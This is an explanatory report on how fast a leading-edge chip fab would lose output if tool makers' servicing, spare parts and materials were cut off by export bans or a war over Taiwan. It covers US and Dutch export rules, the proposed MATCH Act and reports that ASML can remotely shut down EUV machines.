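# How fast a leading-edge chip fab declines when tool servicing and spare parts are cut off

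## How a leading-edge fab depends on its tool makers

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that are later cut into individual chips. Leading-edge fabs use the newest generations of manufacturing technology and make the processors that train and run the largest AI models. The companies that own these fabs buy their machines from other companies. Five firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan supply most of the machines, and they also install them, repair them and deliver the parts.

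This trade becomes strategically important in two situations. An invader could capture a fab in Taiwan, or a blockade could isolate it, leaving its machines intact but cut off from their suppliers. Or governments could forbid tool makers to service the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips on an older kind of lithography machine. Any estimate of how fast output would then fall, particularly of AI chips, has to begin with how a wafer moves through the fab, because that determines which failures matter.

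### From bare wafer to finished chip

A fab builds a chip one patterned layer at a time, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. The 2025 *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, lists the steps for a single layer. A deposition machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material across the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a substance that reacts to light. The lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a mask, the master copy of the pattern, onto the resist, then moves the wafer slightly and repeats until it has printed the whole wafer. Baking and developing fix the pattern. An etching machine then uses reactive gases to remove the film where resist no longer covers it. On some layers, a beam of ions tunes the electrical properties of the silicon. The fab then strips off the remaining resist and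 starts the next layer.

Cleaning machines remove residue along the way. Inspection and measuring machines check whether the new lines have the right width and line up with the layer below, since a small misalignment can ruin a chip.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest, most critical layers of a chip. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most of the layers, even in advanced chips. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine their light through a thin film of water to sharpen the image. A fab without EUV can still make some fine layers by multi-patterning, which means printing one layer in several coarser exposures. Each extra exposure requires more masks and process steps, so a Chinese fab that relies on multi-patterning uses its etching and deposition machines more for each finished wafer than a fab with EUV does.

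Making a chip involves hundreds of steps and checks and can take up to six months, according to ASML. Christian Casar, a head of service at the German laser and electronics maker TRUMPF, told Schilling that it takes "several weeks" (*The reliability of our products is crucial*). Both were speaking of chips in general, and a simple chip with few layers takes far less time than a complex one. A current AI processor has many layers and needs elaborate packaging afterwards, so several months is the safer working figure.

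### Why one missing type of machine stops the line

A wafer must go through its processing steps in order. If every etching machine in a fab stopped, the lithography machines could run a little longer, but wafers would pile up in front of the etchers and the fab would soon stop producing finished wafers. The same is true of simpler machines, such as those that coat and clean wafers.

Inspection is a partial exception, because a wafer can move on to the next step without being checked. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection machine can reveal defects up to a month and a half sooner than the electrical tests at the end of the line. Without such inspection, a fab could spend those weeks making bad wafers before anyone noticed.

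A fab owns many machines of each type, so a loss of support would first reduce its capacity, and the effect on output would depend on which machines failed. The bottleneck is the group of machines whose capacity limits the output of the whole fab. If the etchers could handle 80,000 wafers a month and the EUV machines 60,000, the fab would make 60,000. It could lose a quarter of its etching capacity without losing output, but the first EUV machine to fail would reduce output immediately. Lithography is often the bottleneck by design, because the machines are so expensive that owners want them always busy. But if the etchers decline faster and become the bottleneck, a forecast that tracks only the lithography machines will be too optimistic.

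Availability is the share of time in which a machine is able to process wafers. Martin Sauter, who runs service for TRUMPF's chip-industry lasers, told Schilling that the laser inside an EUV machine's light source is available more than 99% of the time. That figure is for one well-maintained component. The whole machine works only when all its modules do, so ten modules that were each down 1% of the time, at different moments, would keep it idle for about a tenth of the year.

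A machine that is still running can also lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, if it drifts slightly out of adjustment or sheds particles. This can happen even while the fab puts out a normal number of wafers. Stray defects lower yield most for large chips, and AI processors are among the largest chips made.

The last basic quantity is cycle time, the time a wafer takes from entering the fab to leaving it finished. Fabs use EUV mainly for the dense layers near the bottom of the stack, so a wafer that has passed those layers can be finished even if every EUV machine has since failed. For some weeks after a cut-off, an outside observer could therefore learn little about the state of the machines from chip shipments.

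### The five companies

The five main tool makers together hold 80 to 85% of the world market, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House export-control official's testimony to a US House subcommittee. The figure comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation the House Select Committee on the CCP published the month before, so the two sources provide only one estimate. The committee's staff had financial data from all five companies and describe the division of labour as follows.

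| Company | Home country | What it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines, with about 83% of that market |
| Applied Materials | United States | Machines for most steps, though not lithography or resist coating |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition and cleaning machines |
| KLA | United States | Inspection, measurement and other process control |
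| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating and developing, etching, deposition and cleaning machines |

The concentration is greater at the leading edge. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. McGuire puts the five companies' share at 100% for advanced lithography, etching and deposition tools and for all inspection and measuring tools. The last figure is too high, since Japanese firms outside the five, such as Lasertec and Hitachi High-Tech, sell inspection and measuring machines to leading fabs. Those firms do not much reduce a fab's dependence on the five. A fab cannot replace a missing type of machine by buying more of another, and for many steps the alternative to one of the five is another of the five.

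The tool makers depend on suppliers of their own. ASML has about 5,100, and one of them, the German optics firm Carl Zeiss SMT, is its sole source of lenses and mirrors. The House Select Committee quotes ASML's warning to investors that a long interruption at Zeiss would in effect end ASML's business. To maintain its EUV machines without outside help, a fab would have to do the work of ASML and, for some parts, of ASML's suppliers.

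The committee says that fabs cannot keep their production lines "commercially competitive" without a continuing relationship with the five tool makers. This is a limited claim, because a fab in a captured or sanctioned country only has to keep running, not stay competitive, if its government is ready to pay for every chip.

### Support in normal times

Owners want their machines running day and night, and a stopped lithography machine can cost thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML. The company employs around 10,000 people in customer support, according to an undated page on its website, though that figure is probably a few years old. Its total workforce now exceeds 44,000. Some support staff work at or near the customer's fab. ASML profiles one of them, Edison Alameda, a second-line engineer who keeps EUV machines running in Chandler, Arizona, and acts as the link to the customer.

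Much of tool makers' service work aims to prevent failures. ASML's staff use diagnostic data to predict which components will soon have problems, then schedule maintenance and upgrades around the customer's production. Monitoring software checks for machines that have become less productive than expected. Tool makers also provide support remotely. McGuire notes that when the US government restricted servicing at advanced Chinese fabs, American companies stopped both on-site and virtual maintenance there.

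Control software uses measurements from finished layers to calculate corrections for each exposure, and the lithography machine applies them to the wafers that follow. ASML states that its machines could not print the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without this software. Keeping the software accurate as the hardware ages is as much a part of maintenance as replacing worn parts.

ASML says it fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours by storing spares close to customers' machines. TRUMPF similarly keeps spares for its EUV lasers on site and has a warehouse near ASML that delivers every day of the year. With service this fast, a fab has little commercial reason to hold large stocks of its own. The effect of a cut-off therefore depends heavily on where the depots are and who controls them. TRUMPF's service heads told Schilling that the company has a spare-parts centre in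 Taiwan and has been investing in a site there to repair products in large volumes, so an isolated Taiwan would start with some of TRUMPF's stock and repair equipment on the island.

Fabs do part of the servicing themselves. ASML trains customers' engineers in the Netherlands and Taiwan to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, and gives customers documentation and software tools through an online portal. A service contract can leave routine jobs to the fab's technicians and difficult faults to the maker's engineers. In a cut-off, the staff of a fab with this kind of contract would know more about maintaining the tools than the staff of a fab that had bought full cover.

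TRUMPF trains ASML's staff to carry out more than 95% of service actions on the EUV laser without help, and its own specialists handle the rest. This is somewhat encouraging for a fab that wants to service its own tools. But the percentage counts all service actions equally, and a single fault that needs TRUMPF's specialists can put a laser, and with it a whole EUV machine, out of use. TRUMPF's experts also support the trained staff by telephone within half an hour, so even the 95% depends on continued access to TRUMPF.

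Lithography machines can last for decades with support. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all units of the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s. ASML intends to keep the PAS 5500 running until at least 2035, and has had to redesign obsolete electronics, reverse-engineer components and recover lost documentation as experienced engineers retired. These older machines are much simpler than an EUV machine. Their record suggests that a lithography machine runs until something breaks that nobody can replace, rather than for a fixed number of years.

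### What fabs pay for it

Tool makers' accounts give a rough measure of how much support fabs buy. ASML's sales from machines already in the field were 8.2 billion euros in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, or a quarter of its total sales of 32.7 billion. Lam Research (2026) reported $2.47 billion in customer-support revenue for the quarter that ended in June 2026, out of total revenue of $6.72 billion. Adding the previous three quarters, two of which come from an earlier Lam Research release, brings support revenue for the year to about $8.35 billion, or 36% of total revenue.

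Applied Materials' service segment brought in $6.39 billion in fiscal 2025, between a fifth and a quarter of the company's revenue. A Yicai news item, *应用材料第四财季调整后每股收益4.16美元 预估4.06美元* (2026), reports $1.9 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 17% more than a year earlier. The quarterly figure is closer to service revenue alone, because Applied Materials moved its equipment for older, smaller wafers out of the segment at the start of fiscal 2026.

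All of these sums cover more than keeping machines running. ASML (2026) defines its figure as service plus "field options", which include upgrades to installed machines, and Lam's figure includes some new equipment for older chip generations. ASML's service and field option sales rose 26.2% in 2025, and ASML's *Financial performance* attributes the rise partly to upgrades of EUV machines, along with a larger number of machines in the field and heavier use of them by some customers. A fab cut off from its tool makers could do without upgrades but not repairs, and the published accounts do not separate the two.

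Chipmakers treat service as a condition of purchase. In October 2026, Intel told Taiwanese equipment and materials suppliers that they must have spare parts and service capability in place early if they want its business (Chen, 2026, *Intel tells Taiwan's chip suppliers to build service capacity early*).

### Spare parts, consumable parts and process materials

An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts, by McGuire's count, and most of them will never need attention. A working fab takes in three classes of goods, which run out at different speeds and often come from different companies.

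A fab relies on its suppliers to repair failed parts as well as to make new ones. When a TRUMPF plasma generator, which powers the machines that coat wafers, fails, the customer installs a spare and sends the broken unit to a service centre, where technicians restore it to the standard of a new one. Such reuse is common in the industry, and ASML reports a reuse rate of 90% for parts returned from the field and the factory. Because repaired units replenish its stock, a fab can normally draw on more spares than it holds at any one time. After a cut-off, it can no longer send broken units away for repair, so each failure permanently reduces the stock unless local technicians can fix the unit.

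A consumable part wears out in normal use, and technicians replace it on a schedule. In a plasma etching machine, for example, a ring surrounds the wafer to keep the etching even out to the edge, and the plasma that etches the wafer also slowly erodes the ring. A fab can easily predict how many rings it will need, because that depends on how many hours the machine runs. It can therefore work out how long its stock will last, and can make it last longer by processing fewer wafers.

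Process materials, such as photoresist, go onto the wafers themselves. The fab coats each wafer with fresh photoresist before every exposure and strips it off afterwards. Chemical companies supply photoresist, and none of the five tool makers sells it as a main product. A ban on servicing could therefore leave photoresist deliveries untouched, but a blockade of Taiwan would stop them along with the engineers and spare parts.

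## Defining the cut-off: which support stops, and under what rules

Any estimate of how fast a fab declines has to start from which support stops, and for which machines. A fab can lose its American engineers but keep its Dutch ones, lose every foreign engineer but still receive spare parts, or keep both engineers and parts but run out of photoresist. All of these count as a cut-off, but they would damage a fab at very different speeds.

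### Six kinds of support in three situations

On-site engineers, remote help, software, spare parts, consumable parts and process materials reach a fab by different routes, so each can stop without the others. A government can order engineers out within days, but it cannot recall parts the fab already has in stock. Remote help and software updates need only a data connection, so they could continue during a naval blockade that stops all shipments.

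The table compares three situations. In a partial ban, the United States acts alone, as it has towards China's advanced fabs since 2022. In a full allied ban, the Netherlands and Japan join in, and all five big tool makers stop providing support. The third situation is a war, and that column assumes the fab is in Taiwan.

| Support | Partial ban by the United States | Full allied ban | Fab captured or isolated in war |
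|---|---|---|---|
| On-site engineers | American firms withdraw theirs; ASML and Tokyo Electron keep working | All five firms withdraw; engineers hired locally may join the fab | Foreign staff leave; local staff may stay, flee or refuse to work |
| Remote help | Stops for American machines | Stops for all five firms' machines | Stops after capture; continues in isolation while data links work |
| Software updates | Stop for American machines | Stop for all five firms' machines | Same as remote help |
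| Spare parts | American parts stop; Dutch and Japanese parts continue under national licences | Legal supply stops; smuggled, second-hand and copied parts remain | Only the stock in the fab and in depots within reach |
| Consumable parts | Same as spare parts, with more Chinese substitutes | The five firms stop; independent makers may still sell | Stock only, unless a captor brings in Chinese substitutes |
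| Process materials | Mostly continue | Continue unless the ban covers them | Stop in isolation; a captor could bring some from China |

The war column is based on who would control the ports, data links and parts depots, because no statute defines it. Capture and isolation have almost opposite effects. Tool makers would want to help a blockaded fab still under Taiwanese control, and their engineers could guide its technicians through repairs by video. They would refuse the same help to an occupier, but an occupier could ship in chemicals from the Chinese mainland that a blockaded fab could not get. An isolated fab may therefore run short of materials first, while a captured fab may first run short of parts and expertise.

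The partial ban is much milder than either. It ends support from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for many etching, deposition and inspection machines. ASML still services the lithography machines, for which China has no good substitute. The record of Chinese fabs since 2022 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a fab that also lost ASML's support.

### The US rule of October 2022

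The partial ban dates from 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued new rules on chipmaking in China. The rules apply to fabs that make logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, or the denser kinds of DRAM, the working memory of computers.

The rules restrict both goods and people. Anyone who sends such a fab an item covered by US export law needs a licence, however ordinary the item. "US persons" also need a licence to ship goods to these fabs or to service equipment there, even if the equipment contains nothing American. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and American companies and their foreign branches. Without the restriction on US persons, an American tool maker could in principle have kept supporting its Chinese customers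 from a factory in South-East Asia.

The restriction on people took effect five days after the announcement, and American engineers left the Chinese memory maker YMTC almost at once. Fabs making older chips kept their American support, which is a large exception. Lam Research still earned 43% of its revenue in China in the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*.

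Allied firms kept servicing Chinese fabs after the American firms left. ASML told its American employees in October 2022 to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other staff carried on. A year later, the US government exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in allied countries. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter article on the proposed US law discussed below, reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs. This includes machines that the companies can no longer sell there, and equipment in fabs known to make advanced chips.

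The United States can reach allied firms through its foreign direct product rule, which lets it claim control over goods made abroad with American technology or software. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended this rule to many chipmaking machines, but it exempted goods exported from the Netherlands and Japan, on the understanding that the two governments would run comparable controls of their own.

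### Dutch licences, and why a sales ban is not a service ban

Dutch controls first applied to sales. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first delivery of an EUV machine to China. From September 2023 it required export licences for the more capable DUV immersion machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to two older immersion models that Washington had already restricted.

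Chinese fabs spent more than $13 billion stocking up on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and now run over 300, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A ban on new sales limits how fast Chinese capacity can grow, but it doesn't affect these machines as long as ASML may maintain them. A service ban would gradually reduce the capacity that already exists, so a forecast of decline should start from the loss of servicing rather than from the Dutch sales restrictions.

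ASML's service in China also depends on licences that cover spare parts and software updates, and these expire. In August 2024, press reports said that the Dutch government, after long pressure from Washington, planned to let some of them lapse at the end of the year. Prime Minister Dick Schoof replied that his government would also weigh ASML's economic interests, and it did not end ASML's service in China. Still, officials could impose a service ban without a new law by declining to renew the licences.

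### Annual licences for Korean-owned fabs, and the Hua Hong letters

Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, own large fabs in China that depend on American tools. For years, their "validated end-user" status let them receive American machines and parts without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. The department said it intended to license what the fabs needed to keep operating but not to expand or upgrade. It then gave both companies annual licences for 2026.

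These fabs still receive support, but their owners must now work out a year's needs in advance, and the US government can reduce deliveries by changing the terms of the next licence. The Commerce Department's distinction between repairs and upgrades also matters when estimating decline, because a fab that receives repairs but no upgrades can hold its output steady for a long time while its technology falls behind.

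In April 2026 the Commerce Department targeted Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, by letter instead of by published rule. In an "is-informed" letter, officials notify a company that it needs a licence for certain goods or a certain customer, and the requirement applies as soon as the letter arrives. The letter binds only the company that receives it, and the department does not normally publish it, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether spare parts and servicing have stopped along with new machines. A report that Washington has "cut off" a fab in this way is not enough to show that all six kinds of support have ended.

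### The text of the MATCH Act

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill that would move the partial ban closer to a full allied one. It would give allied countries that make key chip tools a deadline to match US controls. If they missed it, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties.

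The bill's strictest provisions apply to "covered facilities", which include any fab in China that makes advanced chips, as defined in existing US export rules. They also include all sites belonging to the chipmakers SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and Hua Hong, or to Chinese tool makers, whatever those sites make. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned advanced fabs. This exemption appears to protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese fabs while they remain Korean-owned, although The Next Web counts them among those at risk.

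The definition of servicing covers both in-person and remote work, including installation, calibration, repair, software and firmware updates, training, process adjustments and sharing good maintenance practice. So ASML could not withdraw its engineers and then advise the fab by telephone, or train the fab's own technicians to take over.

That definition does not include supplying parts, because the bill treats that as an export. The export provisions apply to any "applicable item", meaning anything that falls under US export law or that Washington could bring under it. A foreign-made product qualifies if it has any controlled American content, or if it contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every electronic module in a lithography machine would meet that test. A plain ceramic ring or photoresist contains no chip, but either could still qualify if the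 plant that made it relies on American-derived equipment. As worded, the bill could therefore stop supplies of process materials as well as parts to covered facilities.

ChinaTalk is less sure about parts. DUV machines use excimer lasers as light sources, and these need replacing. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the laser makers, ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, could keep delivering them, and it expects the US administration to enforce no more than the minimum. There is little doubt that the text of the rules covers these lasers, since they are full of electronics, but enforcement is uncertain. An estimate could reasonably treat laser supply as a separate assumption.

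Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported in mid-April that Baumgartner had prepared a milder version of the bill after objections from allies and American companies. He offered it as the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's vote on 22 April. The committee passed the bill 36 to 8.

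| Provision | As introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Needs a licence, with a policy of denial | Needs a licence, with no policy of denial |
| Allied licences for exports to those facilities | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chipmakers covered by name or by reference | SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and many of their partners | SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, where US restrictions already apply |
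| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The row on servicing matters most for the speed of decline. Under the substitute, the Dutch government could meet its obligation by requiring a licence for each service job and then granting it, while exports of parts would still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese fab could then have ASML's engineers on site but no new parts for them to install. The engineers could diagnose faults and recalibrate a machine, but they could not replace a dead laser once the spares were gone.

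The substitute is not entirely consistent on this point. It also requires US officials to certify each year that they and their allies review servicing applications "under the same standard". This requirement immediately follows a clause on exports that sets a presumption of denial, so a strict administration could read the phrase as extending that presumption to servicing.

The original bill's controls also applied beyond covered facilities. They set a policy of denying licences to service listed equipment anywhere in China, including every DUV immersion machine, except at existing foreign-owned fabs. The substitute would require a licence for this work but would not set a policy of denial.

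Senators have kept closer to the original. The US Senate's *MATCH Act Discussion Draft* (2026) retains the 150-day deadline, and the Senate companion bill, S. 4281, retains the policy of denying licences for service at covered facilities. The House and Senate versions differ a good deal on servicing, although ChinaTalk describes them as identical in substance. Much press coverage has continued to report the 150-day deadline and a flat ban on servicing after the House committee had moved away from both.

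### Dutch objections and the bill's status in December 2026

The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese business unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Members of parliament then wrote to US lawmakers, warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's summary of their argument (2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

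IO+ gives the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk. If the two governments look for a compromise, ASML would lose far less revenue by ending service at a few advanced fabs than by giving up the Chinese market. However, how long the existing machines at those fabs last depends on that servicing.

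ASML might not be free to comply fully even if the bill passed. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to follow another country's sanctions. A tool maker could therefore be punished in China for ending its service contracts there, or in the United States for honoring them. ChinaTalk notes that Washington could fine a company that defied it or cut it off from American technology. ASML could hardly survive losing that technology, because Cymer makes its light sources in California. It would therefore probably follow the American rules, though perhaps after some delay.

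The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual US defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In June Baumgartner offered the milder, 240-day text in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news report on Republican Senator Banks' website, said a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act. A letter published by American Compass, a conservative think tank, describes that version as stronger than the one the House committee passed. Neither chamber had held a floor vote on the separate bills by 22 July, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026).

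The outcome was still open in early December. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reported that Congress was due to vote later that month and that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington. "The Netherlands decides its own export control policy," he said. A day later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the proposal too broad. He said the defence bill might leave it out, in which case Congress might not take it up until 2027.

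Even if the bill passed quickly, service would not stop at once. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the allies' deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 with a 150-day limit and on 28 August with a 240-day one, before any extension. Chinese fabs would have at least five months' notice, compared with five days in 2022, and they have been able to follow the bill since April. Under both House texts, officials who extend the deadline must certify that doing so serves national security despite the risk of further Chinese stockpiling. An estimate for a Chinese fab under this law should therefore assume that its owners have already stockpiled spare parts, while a fab in Taiwan might enter a sudden war with little more than its normal stock.

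## Remote shutdown of EUV machines: what has been reported

The cut-offs described so far would leave a fab's machines running at first. But the EUV machines in a captured Taiwanese fab might stop on the first day, because ASML can reportedly disable them remotely. Nearly all public knowledge of this ability traces back to a single news story.

### The Bloomberg report of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, Bloomberg News reported that ASML and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest buyer of EUV machines, "have ways to disable" the machines if China invades Taiwan. Bloomberg Law published the story as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024), and the Taipei Times (2024) and the Bangkok Post ran versions of it.

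Bloomberg named none of its sources. Two people said that US officials had privately told Dutch and Taiwanese officials they were concerned about what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said that the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, and that ASML had reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely. They also said that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

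The central claim is therefore a second-hand account of what ASML told Dutch officials. Bloomberg did not report that anyone had seen a machine shut down remotely.

Bloomberg reported that an EUV machine requires regular servicing and updates, and that "as part of that" ASML can force a shut-off remotely, which would act as a kill switch. This could mean that ASML would send a command over its engineers' remote-support connection or deliver the shutdown inside a software update. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) interprets it the second way. Bloomberg did not report who would order the shutdown or whether anyone could restart a machine afterwards.

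According to the report, the remote shut-off applies only to EUV machines. Its opening says both ASML and TSMC have ways to disable them, but the details that follow concern only ASML. The closest it comes to a detail about TSMC is that ASML offers some customers joint service contracts, which let customers do part of the routine maintenance and access their own machines' systems. TSMC can obviously stop its own machines while its staff control the fab, but the report doesn't say whether it could also do so from outside.

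ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not respond.

### What later headlines added

Other outlets rewrote the story within days, and some made the shutdown sound much more violent. Law (2024), in *TSMC Has Kill Switches Built Into Its EUV Machines*, wrote that the switches would make the machines "self-destruct" as part of a scorched-earth policy. Tom's Hardware's *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* stated as fact that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs have remote self-destruct functions. Bloomberg had described a shut-off of EUV machines, not whole fabs, with no physical damage. This makes a large difference to an estimate of output, because someone might restart a machine that was shut off but not one that was wrecked.

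A second group of reports described the ability to shut the machines down remotely as a device, but Bloomberg reported no special hardware. According to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines*, ASML had installed a switch, and TweakTown's *TSMC's plan if China invades Taiwan involves secret remote kill switches* called the switches "hardware-level". Both outlets also attributed the invasion simulations to ASML, but the Dutch government had run them.

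heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* changed the audience, with ASML giving its assurance to the US government instead of the Dutch. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* narrowed the claim to High-NA machines, a newer generation of EUV that TSMC was not using in production at the time. If Techzine were right, a shutdown in 2024 would have stopped no production in Taiwan.

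All of these articles retell Bloomberg's report, so their number adds nothing to the evidence that ASML can shut machines down.

### Official responses from 2024 to 2026

Taiwan's technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, gave the closest thing to an official confirmation. When a lawmaker asked him about the report a few days after he took office, he replied, "It can be done," according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He was speaking of machinery in any industry, provided it was "linked online". His answer supports the idea that a remote shutdown is technically possible, but he did not say that ASML had shown his government one or that Taiwan had agreed to its use.

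Baazil and Koc (2025), in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, a Dutch book on the political struggle over ASML, treat Wu's answer as confirmation that the kill switch exists and suggest that he may have hoped to deter China. The two had covered ASML for Bloomberg, and they present as their own discovery that ASML employees told Dutch officials about the switch, so the book is not an independent second source. The book adds that governments include the switch in their war simulations, and that plans exist to evacuate TSMC's engineers so that an occupier cannot put them to work. It also reports that a separate idea, blowing up TSMC's fabs, circulated in the Pentagon.

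ASML did not cooperate with the book. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML called statements in a new Dutch book, almost certainly this one, "highly inaccurate". It denied offering to act on behalf of any government or knowingly breaking agreements with governments. The statement does not mention remote shutdown, so it neither confirms nor denies Bloomberg's report.

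In the summer of 2026, ASML responded to a suggestion from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that an EUV machine might have reached China. The company said it monitored its EUV machines online and knew the location of all 340 it had ever made, including 26 it had decommissioned, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* also reports that ASML can account for every installed machine through remote telemetry, data that the machines send back automatically. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML also argued that the machines need constant servicing, so nobody could easily run one without the company's knowledge.

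These replies suggest that Wu's condition normally holds, since the machines are online. They are weaker evidence that a shutdown command exists, because a machine can send data to its maker without accepting a remote command to stop.

The Dutch government has disclosed little. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) answered a member of parliament's questions about the alleged machine in China. He wrote that the government does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries. He was not asked about remote shutdown and did not mention it. The same policy would cover the meeting that Bloomberg described, so little can be inferred from the government's silence.

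ASML can probably shut down an EUV machine remotely if the machine is connected and working normally. Bloomberg had more than one source for the claim, remote shutdown is technically ordinary, and ASML has neither confirmed nor denied the report, though it has publicly rejected other damaging stories. But ASML also has reasons to stay silent. Confirming the report could alarm customers who pay more than 200 million euros for a machine, and denying it would remove whatever deterrent effect it has on China.

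### Stop commands, expiring software and withheld service

The phrase "kill switch" can cover three different kinds of control. With a stop command, ASML would shut down a running machine remotely. With an expiring authorisation, the machine's software or licence would lapse unless ASML renewed it. Withheld service is the cut-off already described, in which ASML stops supporting the machine but does not otherwise interfere with it.

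| | Stop command | Expiring software or licence | Withheld service |
|---|---|---|---|
| When capacity falls | At once | When the current authorisation runs out | Gradually, as faults build up |
| Network connection | Essential when ASML sends the command | Unnecessary for the expiry, though a renewal may require one | Unnecessary |
| What an occupier would need to reverse it | A restart, or control of the software if ASML has locked it | A valid authorisation or working substitute software | Its own parts, engineers and calibration |
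| Public evidence | Bloomberg's anonymous sources | None for EUV machines | American tool makers withdrew service from advanced Chinese fabs in 2022 |

An invader could block a stop command by cutting the connection in time. With expiry, a machine that loses contact with its maker eventually stops, which would make it more dependable against an occupier. But machines in a blockaded fab still in Taiwanese hands might also stop if ASML could not reach them, so TSMC would have good reason to refuse expiry. Bloomberg's reference to "updates" does not show that such an arrangement exists.

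How much of a shutdown an occupier could reverse depends on what it had done to the machine. If the machine had only been stopped, trained operators might be able to restart it with care. If ASML had locked the control software, the occupier would need people who understood that software well, and it could not count on TSMC's engineers to help. Some of the relevant knowledge may already be in China. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that former ASML engineers helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype.

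An occupier who restarted a machine after a remote shutdown would still be far from normal production. Gilli and colleagues argue that owning an EUV machine does not provide the experience, supplier relationships and maintenance skills needed to run it competitively. The occupier would therefore face the same withdrawal of service as if the machine had never been shut down, and would also have lost time.

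### What a shutdown would change in the estimate

A successful remote shutdown would cut EUV capacity to zero on the first day, whereas in a gradual decline capacity starts near its normal level and falls as machines fail. The fab could still finish wafers that had passed their last EUV layer, as it could after any EUV failure.

Suppose a fab finishes 60,000 wafers a month and each wafer takes three months, so about 180,000 are in progress at any time. If wafers pass their last EUV layer halfway through, about 90,000 could still be finished after the EUV machines shut down, provided the other machines keep working. That is six weeks of normal output. The remaining 90,000 could not be finished, because each needs at least one more EUV exposure.

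The shutdown itself removes only the output that the EUV machines would have produced before they failed anyway. If their capacity fell steadily to zero over six months without service, they would process another 180,000 wafers, but if it fell to zero in one month, they would process only 30,000. A remote shutdown therefore matters most if EUV machines can run for a long time without ASML. Bloomberg's sources also said that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. If so, the kill switch they described is of limited importance. Evertiq's *ASML* similarly argued in 2024 that the specialist technicians would probably leave Taiwan in an invasion and that the machines would stop without them.

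Other shortages could further reduce the effect of a remote shutdown. If the captured fab had already run out of photoresist or lost power, its EUV machines would be idle anyway, and shutting them down would not reduce the occupier's chip output until supplies returned.

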